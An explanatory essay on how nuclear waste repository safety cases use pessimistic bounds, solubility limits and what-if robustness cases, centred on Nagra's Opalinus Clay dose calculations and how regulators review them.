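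In October 2003 Nagra presented its latest safety case to a Nuclear Energy Agency meeting. The slides, *Project Entsorgungsnachweis* (Schneider and Zuidema, 2003), gave the aim as "Sufficient safety (vs exact level of safety)". They concluded that bounding and simplified calculations may be acceptable for some cases, and that probabilistic calculations should complement deterministic ones. Nagra was not yet asking for a licence. It wanted the Swiss government to agree that disposal was feasible and to concentrate future work on one type of rock, and the slides explain that the more a decision commits a country to, the more information it needs. Nagra has since applied for a general licence, and the legal test for that has a similar form. According to Nagra's new safety report, the authorities can grant the licence if the protection of people and the environment can be ensured.

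McKinley and colleagues also argue against the probabilistic alternative because they could not see how anyone would validate a probability distribution, whether by studying natural deposits or otherwise. An analyst who sets a maximum for some quantity can test it by looking for a natural setting that exceeds it.

### Physical limits and solubility ceilings

The firmest bounds come from conserved quantities. Some of Nagra's waste would lie in tunnels filled with cement, which makes the surrounding water strongly alkaline, and that water could damage the neighbouring clay. The chemistry is complicated, but the amount of cement in the tunnels is limited. Johnson, Schneider and colleagues (2002) used this limit in *Project Opalinus Clay Safety Report* to calculate that the alkaline water could affect at most about 4 metres of clay. They then assumed that those 4 metres lost all their ability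 to hold radionuclides chemically, and found that the clay as a whole still worked nearly as well.

Water supply sets another limit. Digging a tunnel cracks the surrounding rock, and water could run along the cracks towards the surface. Johnson and colleagues found that the flow rises as the cracked zone becomes more permeable but then levels off, because the clay feeds water in so slowly. Beyond that point, the flow can be bounded without knowing exactly how permeable the cracked zone is.

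A solubility ceiling works in much the same way. Water can hold only a certain concentration of most elements. Once it is saturated, anything more that the waste releases forms a solid and stays near the canister. If Q litres of water flow past the waste each year, and each litre can hold at most C moles of the element, then

release per year ≤ C × Q

however fast the waste dissolves.

McKinley and colleagues give figures for uranium in vitrified waste, the glass left over from reprocessing. About one part in 100,000 of the glass dissolves each year, which would free about 10⁻⁴ moles of uranium, or 24 milligrams. They give a conservative uranium solubility of 7 × 10⁻⁵ moles per litre. Suppose one litre of water passes the glass each year (an invented figure). The water can carry away at most 7 × 10⁻⁵ moles, or about 17 milligrams. If the glass dissolved 100 times faster, it would free 2.4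 grams a year, but the water could still carry away at most 17 milligrams.

In a clay buffer, water hardly flows and radionuclides spread mainly by diffusion, from where they are concentrated to where they are scarce. The ceiling still applies, because it caps the concentration at the inner face of the clay. For a flat layer of area A and thickness d, with a diffusion constant D,

release per year ≤ D × A × C / d

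so doubling the solubility doubles the most that can get through.

Uranium also shows that an upper bound needs less evidence than a best estimate. Laboratory measurements of its solubility under relevant conditions range from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁴ moles per litre, a millionfold spread. Anyone making a best estimate would have to explain the whole spread, but an upper bound only has to be high enough. Deep Swiss groundwaters contain between 2 × 10⁻¹¹ and 5 × 10⁻⁹ moles per litre. At Poços de Caldas in Brazil, water in direct contact with uranium ore contains less than 10⁻⁷, although conditions there favour dissolved uranium more than those in a repository would. McKinley and colleagues concluded that their range of values overestimates the real solubility by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

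Their conservative value is nevertheless a little lower than the highest laboratory results, which they discounted because experimenters find it hard to keep oxygen out and the solids they test are often poorly crystallised. That is probably right, given how well the groundwaters agree, but the ceiling then depends on a judgement about why some measurements were high. McKinley and colleagues acknowledge this, and stress that the conclusion holds only for someone who understands the discrepancy.

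Analysts can concentrate on the few elements for which the assumed solubility limit matters. For caesium and nickel, the Swiss analysts assumed practically unlimited solubility, so they had no limit to validate. The glass contains so little niobium and dissolves so slowly that the niobium released stays far below any solubility limit. For uranium, plutonium, technetium, selenium and a few others, the limit reduces the release considerably, so it needs supporting evidence. McKinley and colleagues wanted stronger evidence for selenium, which becomes poorly soluble only after a chemical change that is very slow at low temperatures unless bacteria help.

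Even unlimited solubility is not always the worst assumption. An element that comes out of solution may form colloids, particles so small that water carries them along, and these can travel more easily than dissolved atoms. Analysts can ignore colloids only if the clay filters them out, so the bound on solubility depends on a separate finding about the clay. Waste that contains organic material or cement is harder to bound because its chemistry may vary from place to place and over time, and a single upper limit on solubility may not cover it.

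### Leaving out processes and barriers that would help

An analyst can leave a process out of the calculations, instead of choosing a pessimistic value for it, if the process could only reduce the dose. Nagra calls some of these omissions "reserve FEPs", after the features, events and processes that analysts list at the start of an assessment. *Project Opalinus Clay FEP Management for Safety Assessment* (Gribi, Johnson and colleagues, 2002) defines them as processes that will probably occur and will benefit safety, but that analysts have deliberately excluded from the calculations. Nagra keeps a list of them and hopes to include them in later assessments, when it has adequate models and data.

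The 2002 list includes the tendency of radionuclides to stick to rust from the canisters or become trapped in newly formed minerals. It also includes the effect of natural atoms of certain elements already dissolved in the clay's water. Because of these atoms, the water can dissolve less of the same elements from the waste before reaching its solubility limit.

The analysts can also assume that a whole barrier gives no protection. Spent fuel sits in corrosion-resistant zirconium alloy tubes, which would probably keep water away from the fuel for a while after the canister failed, but Johnson and colleagues ignored that protection. They also ignored the rock layers above and below the Opalinus Clay, the rock in which Nagra planned to build. In the main calculation, a radionuclide that has crossed 40 metres of this clay instantly reaches the valley gravels near the surface, although more than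 100 metres of other rock may lie in between.

Nagra also ran the calculation with those layers included, so it knows the size of this reserve. If radionuclides move vertically through the extra rock, the peak dose from spent fuel is about half as large and comes more than two million years later. If they travel sideways along thin water-bearing beds for 15 to 25 kilometres, the peak dose is about 13 times smaller. Nagra can therefore claim a safety margin between 2 and 13 times wider than its main result suggests, without having to prove which route the radionuclides will take.

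Leaving a helpful process out of the analysis is not always pessimistic. Minerals that take up radionuclides normally help, but if the water chemistry later changed, they might dissolve and quickly release what they had collected over a long time. An analysis that omits the uptake also omits this late pulse. Johnson and colleagues note this exception in their table of uncertainties.

### Nagra's reference case for Opalinus Clay

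The Swiss government had asked for proof that the country had a suitable place for its nuclear waste. Nagra responded in 2002 with a study of the Zürcher Weinland, a district north of Zurich. Johnson and colleagues assumed 2,065 steel canisters of spent fuel and 730 of vitrified waste, with some long-lived intermediate-level waste in separate tunnels. Their main calculation, the reference case, follows the expected course of events but includes several pessimistic assumptions, such as all the canisters failing at the same moment, 10,000 years after closure.

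The calculated dose from spent fuel peaks at 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ millisieverts a year, about one million years from now. The peak is 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ for vitrified waste and 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ for intermediate-level waste. The Swiss guideline is 0.1 millisieverts a year, about 2,000 times the spent fuel peak and more than 700,000 times the vitrified waste peak. Johnson and colleagues shaded the region below 10⁻⁷ on their graphs because they considered doses that small radiologically meaningless. A more precise estimate for vitrified waste would not help anyone make a decision.

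Nagra's companion report on models and data, *Project Opalinus Clay*, advises readers to treat all the calculated doses as upper bounds rather than predictions, since every case contains some conservative or pessimistic assumptions. Nagra also carried out a "bias audit", which classified the simplifications in each case by how realistic, conservative or pessimistic they were. This partly addresses the British operators' complaint that analysts lose track of how cautious they have been.

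Johnson and colleagues then made individual assumptions harsher. They called the new values pessimistic, but most were within the range the evidence allowed, so Vigfusson and colleagues would call them conservative. The table gives the resulting peak doses in millisieverts a year.

| Change to the reference case | Spent fuel | Vitrified waste |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Pessimistic chemistry around the canisters | under 10% higher | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
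| Pessimistic chemistry around the canisters and in the rock | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Ten times more water flowing through the rock | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Pessimistic diffusion through the rock | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Glass dissolving about 100 times faster | no change | slightly higher |

Pessimistic assumptions about chemistry only double the dose from spent fuel, because most of that dose comes from iodine-129. Some of the iodine sits in gaps in the fuel and escapes as soon as water gets in. Iodine dissolves readily and hardly sticks to clay even in the reference case, so harsher chemistry removes little protection. For vitrified waste, the same assumptions raise the dose nearly 80 times because of selenium-79, whose solubility Johnson and colleagues raised from 5 × 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ moles per litre, a factor of 2,000. Four years earlier, McKinley and colleagues had singled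 out selenium as an element whose solubility limit needed better evidence. Even if that limit were wrong by a factor of 2,000, the dose would still be 10,000 times below the guideline.

How fast the glass dissolves hardly affects the dose. Many of the important elements are already at their solubility limits, so if the glass releases them faster, the excess turns solid beside the canister. Iodine has no such limit, but it takes so long to cross the clay that its dose peaks after about a million years. At the rate McKinley and colleagues used, the glass would dissolve in roughly 100,000 years, but the clay spreads the iodine out so much that the peak at the far end would be nearly the same if the glass released it over 1,000 years. A shorter canister life makes little difference for the same reason. When Johnson and colleagues assumed that every canister failed after 1,000 years instead of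 10,000, the total dose from all the waste rose by less than a tenth.

Ten times more water flowing through the clay raises the doses only by a factor of three or four, because diffusion carries the radionuclides through the clay whether or not the water moves. In the reference case, less than a millilitre of water a year passes through each square metre of clay. Faster diffusion has the largest effect on spent fuel because it lets carbon-14 through. Carbon-14 has a half-life of about 5,700 years, and in the reference case most of it decays before it can cross the clay. With faster diffusion, the total dose peaks after only 18,000 years.

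In all these results the clay provides most of the containment, so the bound is only as reliable as the evidence that water barely moves through it. Schneider and Zuidema presented measurements of heavy forms of hydrogen and oxygen in water from a borehole at Benken, in the study area. The amounts change with depth in the pattern that diffusion alone would produce over about a million years, with no sign of flow. This record covers about as much time as the calculation does, which no laboratory test can do.

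Johnson and colleagues also calculated that if ten ice ages pressed water out of the clay over the next million years, the dose from spent fuel would rise by a factor of 1.6. A drier, warmer climate would have a larger effect, raising the total dose about elevenfold to 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ millisieverts a year, which is higher than the total dose for any of the changes in the table. The reference case assumes today's climate by convention, so it cannot serve as an upper bound on the dose if the climate changes.

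In one variation, the analysts made the cracked zone around the tunnels 100 times more permeable, expecting to test a faster way out for radionuclides, but the dose fell very slightly. The extra flow diverted radionuclides into the long, backfilled access tunnels and away from the shorter path through the rock. It would therefore have been wrong to call the more permeable zone pessimistic without calculating its effect.

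Changing one assumption at a time can also miss a bad combination. Raising selenium's solubility 2,000-fold increased the dose only about 80-fold, probably because the glass then released selenium more slowly than the water could carry it away. If so, fast-dissolving glass would matter after all under the pessimistic chemistry. To check for such combinations, Johnson and colleagues varied all the inputs together in a probabilistic calculation, and the results stayed well below the guideline. That calculation covered more combinations, but its diffusion constants went up to only three times the reference value, whereas the fixed cases had used ten times for some elements.

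### Failed bounds and small margins

If an upper bound on the dose is below the limit, the true dose is too, but if the bound is above the limit, the true dose may be on either side. Suppose that a repository would really give people 0.002 millisieverts a year, and that its analysts make three assumptions that each raise the calculated dose tenfold. They will report 2 millisieverts, twenty times the Swiss limit, even though the true dose is a fiftieth of that limit. The regulator can't tell from this result whether the site is dangerous, and still has no grounds for granting a licence.

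The developer can then replace some of the pessimistic assumptions with realistic ones, do research to tighten them, or improve the design. Reserve FEPs can help identify possible protection that was left out of the calculation. But the replacements need as much evidence as any realistic estimate, and if the developer relaxes one assumption after another until the result passes, the result may no longer be a bound. A reviewer would want to see that new evidence justified each change, and that the developer had looked just as hard for evidence that would raise the calculated dose.

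Bounding calculations also have to cover every process that matters, and the IAEA warns that they are of limited use otherwise. It thinks that simple bounding calculations are unlikely to make a safety case by themselves, and recommends using them alongside other evidence, such as natural deposits that have held their uranium for very long periods.

McKinley and colleagues accepted their very high solubilities only because the study had to show that the concept was feasible. Uneven caution can distort a comparison of rocks or designs, and they thought validation would have to be much stricter for that purpose. The later Swiss site search used the dose as a pass mark. According to atw's *Interview mit Philipp Senn* (2024), the authorities set a protection goal of 0.1 millisieverts a year and 13 criteria covering matters such as the rock's properties, its long-term stability and how reliably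 geologists could describe it. Although the Zürcher Weinland had passed by a factor of 2,000, Nagra proposed a different region, Nördlich Lägern, in 2022 and applied for a general licence there in November 2024.

A safety case can absorb more pessimism when its estimates fall further below the regulatory guideline. Nagra's calculated dose for spent fuel could be exaggerated tenfold three more times and still be half the guideline, so the compounding of cautious assumptions hardly matters there. At the Cumbrian site, the mean risk to the well user is less than half the guidance level, and a single tenfold exaggeration would push it over. The margin can also vary within one project. For a future borehole that passes close to two canisters and has a high flow of water through it, Johnson and colleagues calculated a dose of 0.014 millisieverts a year, about a seventh of the guideline.

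## The case for testing robustness with what-if calculations

A pessimistic bound stops being useful if reality is worse than the bound. People who favour what-if calculations examine that case by assuming something the evidence does not support, calculating the dose and comparing it with the limit. If the repository still passes, the forecast could be badly wrong without changing the decision.

In Nagra's 2002 safety case, Johnson and colleagues thought that their figure for the flow of water through the Opalinus Clay could be wrong by a factor of about ten. They also calculated the dose for a flow 100 times the reference value, which is higher than the evidence supports. The calculated dose from spent fuel was 0.0019 millisieverts a year, about a fiftieth of the Swiss guideline of 0.1. A regulator therefore does not have to decide whether the real flow is two or eight times the reference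 value, because the flow would have to be more than 100 times that value before the dose could approach the guideline.

This reasoning works only if the dose keeps rising as the flow increases. If the dose peaked at 30 times the reference flow and then fell, an acceptable result at 100 times would not rule out an unacceptable one at 30 times, so analysts also need to calculate the dose at some flows in between.

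Unlike a pessimistic bound, a what-if case needs no proof that reality cannot be worse, so it can test quantities for which nobody has found a physical limit. But it covers only the errors somebody thought of, and it relies on the same model as the forecast. The case with 100 times more water changes one number and keeps the equations and the assumption that the clay is uniform. If the equations are wrong, the what-if dose is wrong too. Johnson and colleagues partly dealt with this by also changing their assumptions about the rock, adding fractures they did not expect to exist.

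### Disturbing the "pillars of safety"

The number of assumptions that lack evidence is unlimited, so an analyst needs a rule for choosing which to test. Johnson and colleagues considered only cases that disturb a key property of a "pillar of safety", their name for a feature the repository depends on for protection. They identified the pillars by considering what each part of the system does and calculating how much it contributes. They settled on the deep location, the clay rock, the chemistry of the underground water, the bentonite buffer, the slow-dissolving fuel and glass, and the steel canisters.

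The rule excludes cases that could not affect the result. For example, the reference case already ignores any containment by the thin stainless steel flasks around the glass, so assuming that the flasks fail would change nothing.

For each pillar, the analyst identifies the property that provides the protection and assumes it is worse than expected. The clay protects people because water hardly moves through it, it has no open fractures, and radionuclides must cross at least 40 metres of it. Johnson and colleagues raised the flow, added fractures and cut the distance to 30 metres. To disturb the chemistry, they assumed that oxidising substances, which form when radiation splits water at the surface of the fuel, spread through everything around the canisters. Some radionuclides dissolve more easily and stick less well under those conditions. In other cases they assumed that the fuel dissolved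 10 or 100 times faster, or that iodine did not stick to anything.

Two further cases involve gas from the corroding steel. In one, the gas immediately opens a path through the clay and carries carbon-14 with it. The other assumes that the clay is completely impermeable. The trapped gas then pushes contaminated water out of the intermediate-level waste tunnels and up the access ramp, even though impermeable clay sounds like an improvement. In the harsher version of this case, the tunnels lose all their mobile radionuclides within 10,000 years.

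Johnson and colleagues mostly avoided combining several very unlikely failures, with one exception. In that case, canisters last 100 years instead of 10,000, the fuel and its metal cladding break down ten times faster, and the chemistry is unfavourable both around the waste and in the rock. They calculated this case with the reference flow of water, and again with 10 and 100 times that flow.

### The 2002 results

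The table gives the peak doses in millisieverts a year. A dash means that Johnson and colleagues gave no separate result for that waste.

| Assumption | Spent fuel | Vitrified waste | Intermediate-level waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| No water flow through the clay | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 times more water flow | 1.9 × 10⁻³ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
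| One fracture through the tunnels | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| One fracture, ten times more conductive | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻² |
| Two of the more conductive fractures | 2.7 × 10⁻³ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | – |
| 30 metres of clay instead of 40 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iodine sticks to nothing | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Oxidising conditions around the waste | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | – | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
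| Fuel dissolves 10 times faster | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | – | – |
| Fuel dissolves 100 times faster | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | – | – |
| Cladding corrodes 10 times faster | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | – | – |
| Gas carries carbon-14 straight through the clay (carbon-14 only) | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ | – | 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gas pushes all mobile radionuclides up the ramp | – | – | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Combined case, reference flow | 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
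| Combined case, 10 times more flow | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Combined case, 100 times more flow | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 9.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ |

The highest dose in the table, 0.011 millisieverts a year, is about a ninth of the guideline. It comes from a fracture through the intermediate-level waste, even though that waste gives only a tenth of the dose from spent fuel in the reference case. A fracture through the spent fuel and glass gives a lower dose because it touches only one canister in each of their 27 tunnels, or about 1% of the tunnels' length. The intermediate-level waste isn't kept separate in such canisters, and the analysts assumed that everything that escaped from it flowed into the fracture.

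Several of the other assumptions have only mild effects. Iodine-129 contributes most of the dose from spent fuel and hardly sticks to clay, so assuming that none of it sticks only about doubles the dose. The time a substance needs to diffuse through a layer varies with the square of the layer's thickness, so cutting the clay from 40 metres to 30 shortens that time by nearly half and raises the dose by a factor of 1.7.

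The spent fuel dose is the same under oxidising conditions as when the fuel simply dissolves ten times faster. The analysts assumed faster dissolution in both cases, so losing the chemical protection around the canisters added almost nothing to the peak dose.

When the fuel dissolves 100 times faster, the dose rises only tenfold, probably because the iodine runs out. In the reference case, about 9% of the iodine-129 in a typical fuel escapes as soon as water reaches the fuel, and less than 5% of the fuel dissolves in the first million years. Even if all the fuel dissolved quickly, it would release at most eleven times as much iodine as that initial 9%, so still faster dissolution could hardly raise the dose.

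The combined case tests whether separate failures make each other worse. Without extra water, the poor canisters, fuel and chemistry raise the spent fuel dose about ninefold. 100 times more water alone raises it about 40-fold. If the two effects multiplied, the dose would rise about 350-fold, but the calculated increase is about 210-fold. The effects overlap somewhat because both shorten the same delay.

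Johnson and colleagues also repeated three of the what-if cases (100 times more water, the less conductive fracture and the oxidising conditions) with random values for the other inputs. They did this to check what would happen if an unsupported assumption coincided with unfavourable values for the other inputs. The results stayed well below the regulatory constraint for every type of waste they tested.

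### Why the dose responds unevenly to water flow

Ten times more water through the clay raises the spent fuel dose only fourfold, to 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ millisieverts a year. Another factor of ten in the flow then raises it tenfold. A rough formula fits all four of Nagra's results, including the one with no flow, to within a quarter. If F is the flow as a multiple of the reference flow,

dose ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ + 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ × F

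The first term is the dose from diffusion alone, and the second is the dose added by moving water. The formula is only a fit to the results and is not part of Nagra's model. At the reference flow the two terms are about equal. Multiplying F by ten increases only the second term, so the total rises much less than tenfold. Moving water then supplies about nine-tenths of the dose, so the next tenfold increase in flow raises the total almost tenfold. Johnson and colleagues likewise explain that at high flows, moving water takes over from diffusion and the dose rises in proportion to the flow.

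The extra water brings iodine to the surface sooner and over a shorter period, but it does not bring much more in total. In the reference case, about 69% of the iodine-129 in spent fuel decays before it leaves the fuel, and in Nagra's model the flow through the clay does not affect how fast the fuel dissolves. Most of the iodine that leaves the fuel eventually gets through the clay, since its half-life is 16 million years. The peak comes about a million years after closure at the reference flow, after 380,000 years with ten times more water and after about 60,000 with 100 times more. Because the iodine arrives over a shorter period, people alive at the peak receive a larger share of it each year.

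At 100 times the reference flow, the calculated dose is 40 times the reference value. An analyst who tested only the tenfold increase in flow, which raises the dose fourfold, could have wrongly concluded that the clay offsets most of the effect of extra water. Extending that pattern to 100 times the flow would give a dose only about 16 times the reference value.

### The charge of arbitrariness

At the request of the Swiss Federal Office of Energy, nine specialists spent about seven months on an international review of the 2002 safety case. Their report, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety of Disposal of Spent Fuel, HLW and Long-lived ILW in Switzerland* (2004), praises the what-if cases as good complementary support for confidence in the repository. The reviewers noted that such cases interest regulators and the public. They also thought that Nagra's cases had succeeded largely because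 the Opalinus Clay retains radionuclides so well.

The reviewers' main criticism was that the choice of cases is "subjective and hence somewhat arbitrary", which Nagra acknowledged. The cases do not match the pillars of safety one to one, and the reviewers asked for clearer criteria in future. For example, several cases in the table impair the clay, but short-lived canisters appear only in combination with other failures. No case disturbs the deep location, though Nagra treated future drilling separately.

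They also remarked that one should be able to make a safety case using only the actual ranges of uncertainty. That is true if the ranges are right, but what-if cases are meant for the possibility that they are wrong. Expectations for the interim cap at the Cumbrian site, for example, turned out to be wrong.

Nagra defended the list by saying that it was never meant to be complete, and that it had picked a few typical cases to show how the repository behaves under extreme conditions. This answers the complaint that cases are missing, but it also means that a developer cannot use the results to claim that the repository would survive anything. Counting the cases that the repository passed does not help either, because some of them could hardly have gone badly. Stopping all flow through the clay could only reduce the dose, and the faster cladding corrosion affected a part that contributes almost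 nothing to the peak.

The pillar rule is a better answer because it stops a developer from disturbing only unimportant parts. But it does not specify how much to disturb them, so it gives no basis for increasing water flow 100-fold rather than 30-fold or 1,000-fold. Some properties have a natural extreme, which avoids this problem. For example, a calculation can assume that no iodine sticks to clay, and no critic can ask for a harsher version of that case. Water flow and fractures have no such limit, and disturbing them produced the highest doses.

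Even the line between what-if cases and ordinary ones depends on judgement. Johnson and colleagues define a what-if case as one outside the range that evidence supports. Yet they write in their table of uncertainties that current understanding does not totally exclude undetected fractures like the less conductive ones they tested. By their definition, those fractures belong among the realistic cases, where the dose has to meet the guideline. The calculated dose for all the waste together, 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ millisieverts a year, does meet it, so the label made no difference. If the dose had exceeded the guideline, a developer could have used the label to excuse it.

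What-if cases are not always the worst cases in a safety case. The highest dose Nagra reported in 2002 was 0.014 millisieverts from a future borehole, which it classed as a scenario of human action rather than a what-if case.

### Looking for cliff edges

An analyst can increase a disturbance until the dose exceeds the limit and report the size at which this happens, rather than choosing a size in advance. Readers can then compare this breaking point with the evidence and judge how likely a disturbance that large is.

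The search also shows whether safety declines gradually or suddenly. Reactor engineers call a sudden loss of safety a cliff edge. A flood just below the level of a plant's emergency generators does no harm, but a slightly higher one can cut off the cooling, as the tsunami did at Fukushima in 2011. If a repository had a cliff edge just beyond the largest disturbance tested, its good results would be misleading.

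Johnson and colleagues looked for sudden changes in dose by running 1,000 random combinations of inputs for each type of waste. The dose varied smoothly. The worst run for spent fuel combined nine times the reference flow, a tenth of the normal sorption of iodine, and an unusually large share of iodine escaping at once. Its peak dose was still at least 100 times below the guideline. However, the inputs stayed within ranges that the experts considered plausible, so the runs could not show whether the dose would jump outside those ranges.

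Johnson and colleagues used simplified models and deliberately went beyond the plausible ranges, partly to find where each barrier would break down. They measured a barrier's performance by the share of a radionuclide that decays on the way through it. The backfilled access ramp should carry about a litre of water a year. The flow would have to exceed about 100 litres a year before that share starts to fall for carbon-14 or caesium-135, and about 10,000 litres for neptunium-237. The cracked rock around the shaft is less effective. It starts to lose its effect on carbon-14 at a tenth of a litre a year, well below the expected flow of about a litre. But the tunnels and the shaft make almost no difference to the total dose, so the repository can still work if this barrier fails.

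The published results allow a rough estimate of some breaking points for the repository as a whole. At 100 times the reference flow, the spent fuel dose is about a fiftieth of the guideline. If it kept rising in proportion to the flow, it would reach the guideline at about 5,000 times the reference flow. The iodine dose stops rising at about that point, because the bentonite buffer then controls how fast iodine gets out. But somewhere between 100 and 1,000 times the reference flow, much more carbon-14 starts to come through before it decays. Johnson and colleagues gave no total dose for flows above 100 times the reference value, so the real breaking point could be well below 5,000 times. Even a breaking point of 1,000 times would leave a wide margin over the factor-of-ten uncertainty they considered.

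The fractures are more worrying. A fracture's transmissivity measures how much water it carries under a given pressure difference. Nagra expected no permanent fractures with a transmissivity above about 10⁻¹⁰ square metres per second, because the clay swells and seals them. Under the conditions assumed in the what-if case, a fracture with that transmissivity carries about three litres a year for every metre of its width. When Johnson and colleagues raised the transmissivity tenfold, the dose from intermediate-level waste rose by a factor of nearly 80.

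This steep rise has more than one cause. The extra water washes radionuclides out of the tunnels and carries them along the fracture faster, leaving less time for them to diffuse into the clay on either side. In the usual theory of flow along fractures, the delay from that diffusion is inversely proportional to the square of the flow. Less of the waste also decays on the way. The peak for all the waste together moves from about 14,000 years after closure to about 1,400. Only about a sixth of the carbon-14 has decayed by the earlier date, compared with more than four-fifths by the later one.

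Nagra's list of cases stops there, at 0.011 millisieverts a year. If another tenfold increase in transmissivity raised the dose in proportion, the dose would reach 0.11, slightly above the guideline. It might level off before that, since the tunnels contain a limited amount of waste, or it might climb more steeply. A fracture 100 times more conductive than Nagra expected is the smallest error in the published cases that seems able to push the dose over the limit. Wrong assumptions about how fast the fuel dissolves or how well iodine sticks cannot push it over by themselves, because the dose levels off or the property reaches zero first. A programme with money for one more study would learn more from testing how well the clay seals its fractures than from testing the fuel again.

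### Which limit applies

A breaking point depends on the limit the analyst uses, and countries disagree about the right limit for events that are very unlikely or that the evidence rules out. The Swiss guideline in force in 2002 applied the 0.1 millisievert limit to processes that could reasonably be expected. For unlikely ones, it limited the risk of death to one in a million a year, and it let developers leave out extremely unlikely events. Johnson and colleagues compared their what-if doses with the 0.1 millisievert limit, a stricter test than the rules required.

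Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which is responsible for the country's spent fuel, compares the dose from the expected course of events with 0.3 millisieverts a year, and the dose from disruptive scenarios with 1 millisievert a year. In one disruptive scenario, every container fails after 60,000 years. If the dose in a disruptive scenario exceeds 1 millisievert a year, the organisation also considers how likely the scenario is and how cautious the calculation was. Measured against that figure, Nagra's worst what-if case would have a margin of about 90 instead of nine.

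Germany put what-if cases into law in 2020. Its ordinance on repository safety caps the dose at 0.01 millisieverts a year for expected developments and at 0.1 for those that are not expected but possible. A further class, "hypothetical developments", covers developments that can reasonably be ruled out even on unfavourable assumptions. These have no dose cap, and the developer uses them to improve the design and test its robustness.

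The Canadian approach has the advantage that a developer knows beforehand what counts as a bad result. It suits events that are unlikely but possible, for which a country may sensibly accept a higher dose. It is harder to defend for an event that the evidence excludes, because there is no obvious reason to choose 1 millisievert over 10. The German approach avoids inventing a limit, but a developer can never fail the test, so the test's value depends on whether reviewers make the developer respond to a poor result. Neither approach specifies which hypothetical cases the developer must calculate, so the reviewers' complaint about Nagra's choices would apply in both countries.

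Nagra still relies on the same kind of argument. The current version of the safety report for its 2024 licence application, *Rahmenbewilligungsgesuch für das geologische Tiefenlager* (2025), concludes that a repository at Haberstal, in the Nördlich Lägern region, would meet the regulator's criteria by large margins in every possible or conceivable scenario, and even in unrealistic ones. This is a stronger claim than Nagra made in 2002, when it presented its what-if cases only as examples. The official review is under way, and Nagra is publishing its answers to the reviewers' questions in a separate report.

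Nagra staff describe some of the tests behind that confidence in *Sensitivity analysis of the natural-barrier-based Swiss repository system* (Vietor, Schnellmann and colleagues, 2025). They calculated the dose with canisters that last only 1,000 years, the shortest life the regulator allows, and it remained a small fraction of the limit. Assuming a backfill that holds radionuclides less well changed the dose very little. Most radionuclides decay within the first few metres of the clay. Vietor and colleagues conclude that the rock alone would keep the dose far below the limit, so engineers can design the canisters and backfill mainly for the years of operation and the early period after closure.

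The 2004 reviewers had drawn a more cautious lesson from similar results. They agreed that the clay could make up for poor canisters and poor waste forms, but they urged Nagra to keep a robust set of engineered barriers anyway. If a developer uses a good what-if result to justify a weaker canister, the short canister life changes from an extreme assumption into part of the design, and the margin that the test revealed can no longer cover a mistake about the clay.

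## How anyone can know that an assumption errs on the safe side

For both a pessimistic bound and a what-if case, an analyst changes something for the worse. Sceptics ask how the analyst knows which direction is worse. Calling a high corrosion rate pessimistic assumes that faster corrosion leads to a higher dose, and that belief is a small model of the repository. If the model is wrong, the high rate may lower the calculated dose while everyone thinks it raises it. On this view, bounding requires the knowledge of the repository that it was supposed to do without.

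Vigfusson and colleagues partly concede this in their practical definitions. A model counts as conservative only if someone demonstrates that it overestimates the repository's impact compared with a calculation that includes all the relevant phenomena. An analyst who could do the fuller calculation would have little use for the conservative model. A pessimistic value, such as a physical limit, is supposed to make the comparison unnecessary.

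The requirement is easier to see as a formula. Let D(x, y) be the true dose when the assumption in question has the value x and everything else about the repository has the values y. A choice x* is pessimistic only if

D(x*, y) ≥ D(x, y) for every possible x and every possible y

The analyst needs to know only the direction of the effect, not its size. An analyst can see that ten centimetres of copper should last longer than five without understanding copper chemistry. But the analyst can get the direction wrong when it depends on y, or when the model leaves out something that affects the true dose.

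### Assumptions that change direction

Suppose groundwater flows past a clay buffer and picks up the radionuclides that diffuse out of it. Faster water spends less time in contact with the clay, so in the usual theory the yearly release grows only with the square root of the flow. If 100 litres a year carry away 10 units, 400 litres carry away 20. Each litre then contains 0.05 units instead of 0.1, so somebody who drinks two litres a day from a well supplied by this water receives half the dose. An analyst who assumes the higher flow as a precaution will therefore underestimate the dose if the real flow is lower.

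Choosing the lowest flow does not solve the problem, because slow water gives the radionuclides time to decay on the way. If the travel time is k/q, where q is the flow and k a constant, and λ is the radionuclide's decay rate, then

concentration in the well ∝ (1/√q) × e^(−λk/q)

This is highest when q = 2λk and the journey takes about 0.72 half-lives. That is about 4,100 years for carbon-14 and about 11.5 million years for iodine-129, so no single flow is pessimistic for both.

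Whether assuming a higher flow errs on the safe side also depends on where the diluting water comes from. In Nagra's study of the Opalinus Clay, the dose rose with the flow through the clay, because the dilution happened in the groundwater of the valley gravels, and the analysts did not increase the flow there when they increased it in the clay.

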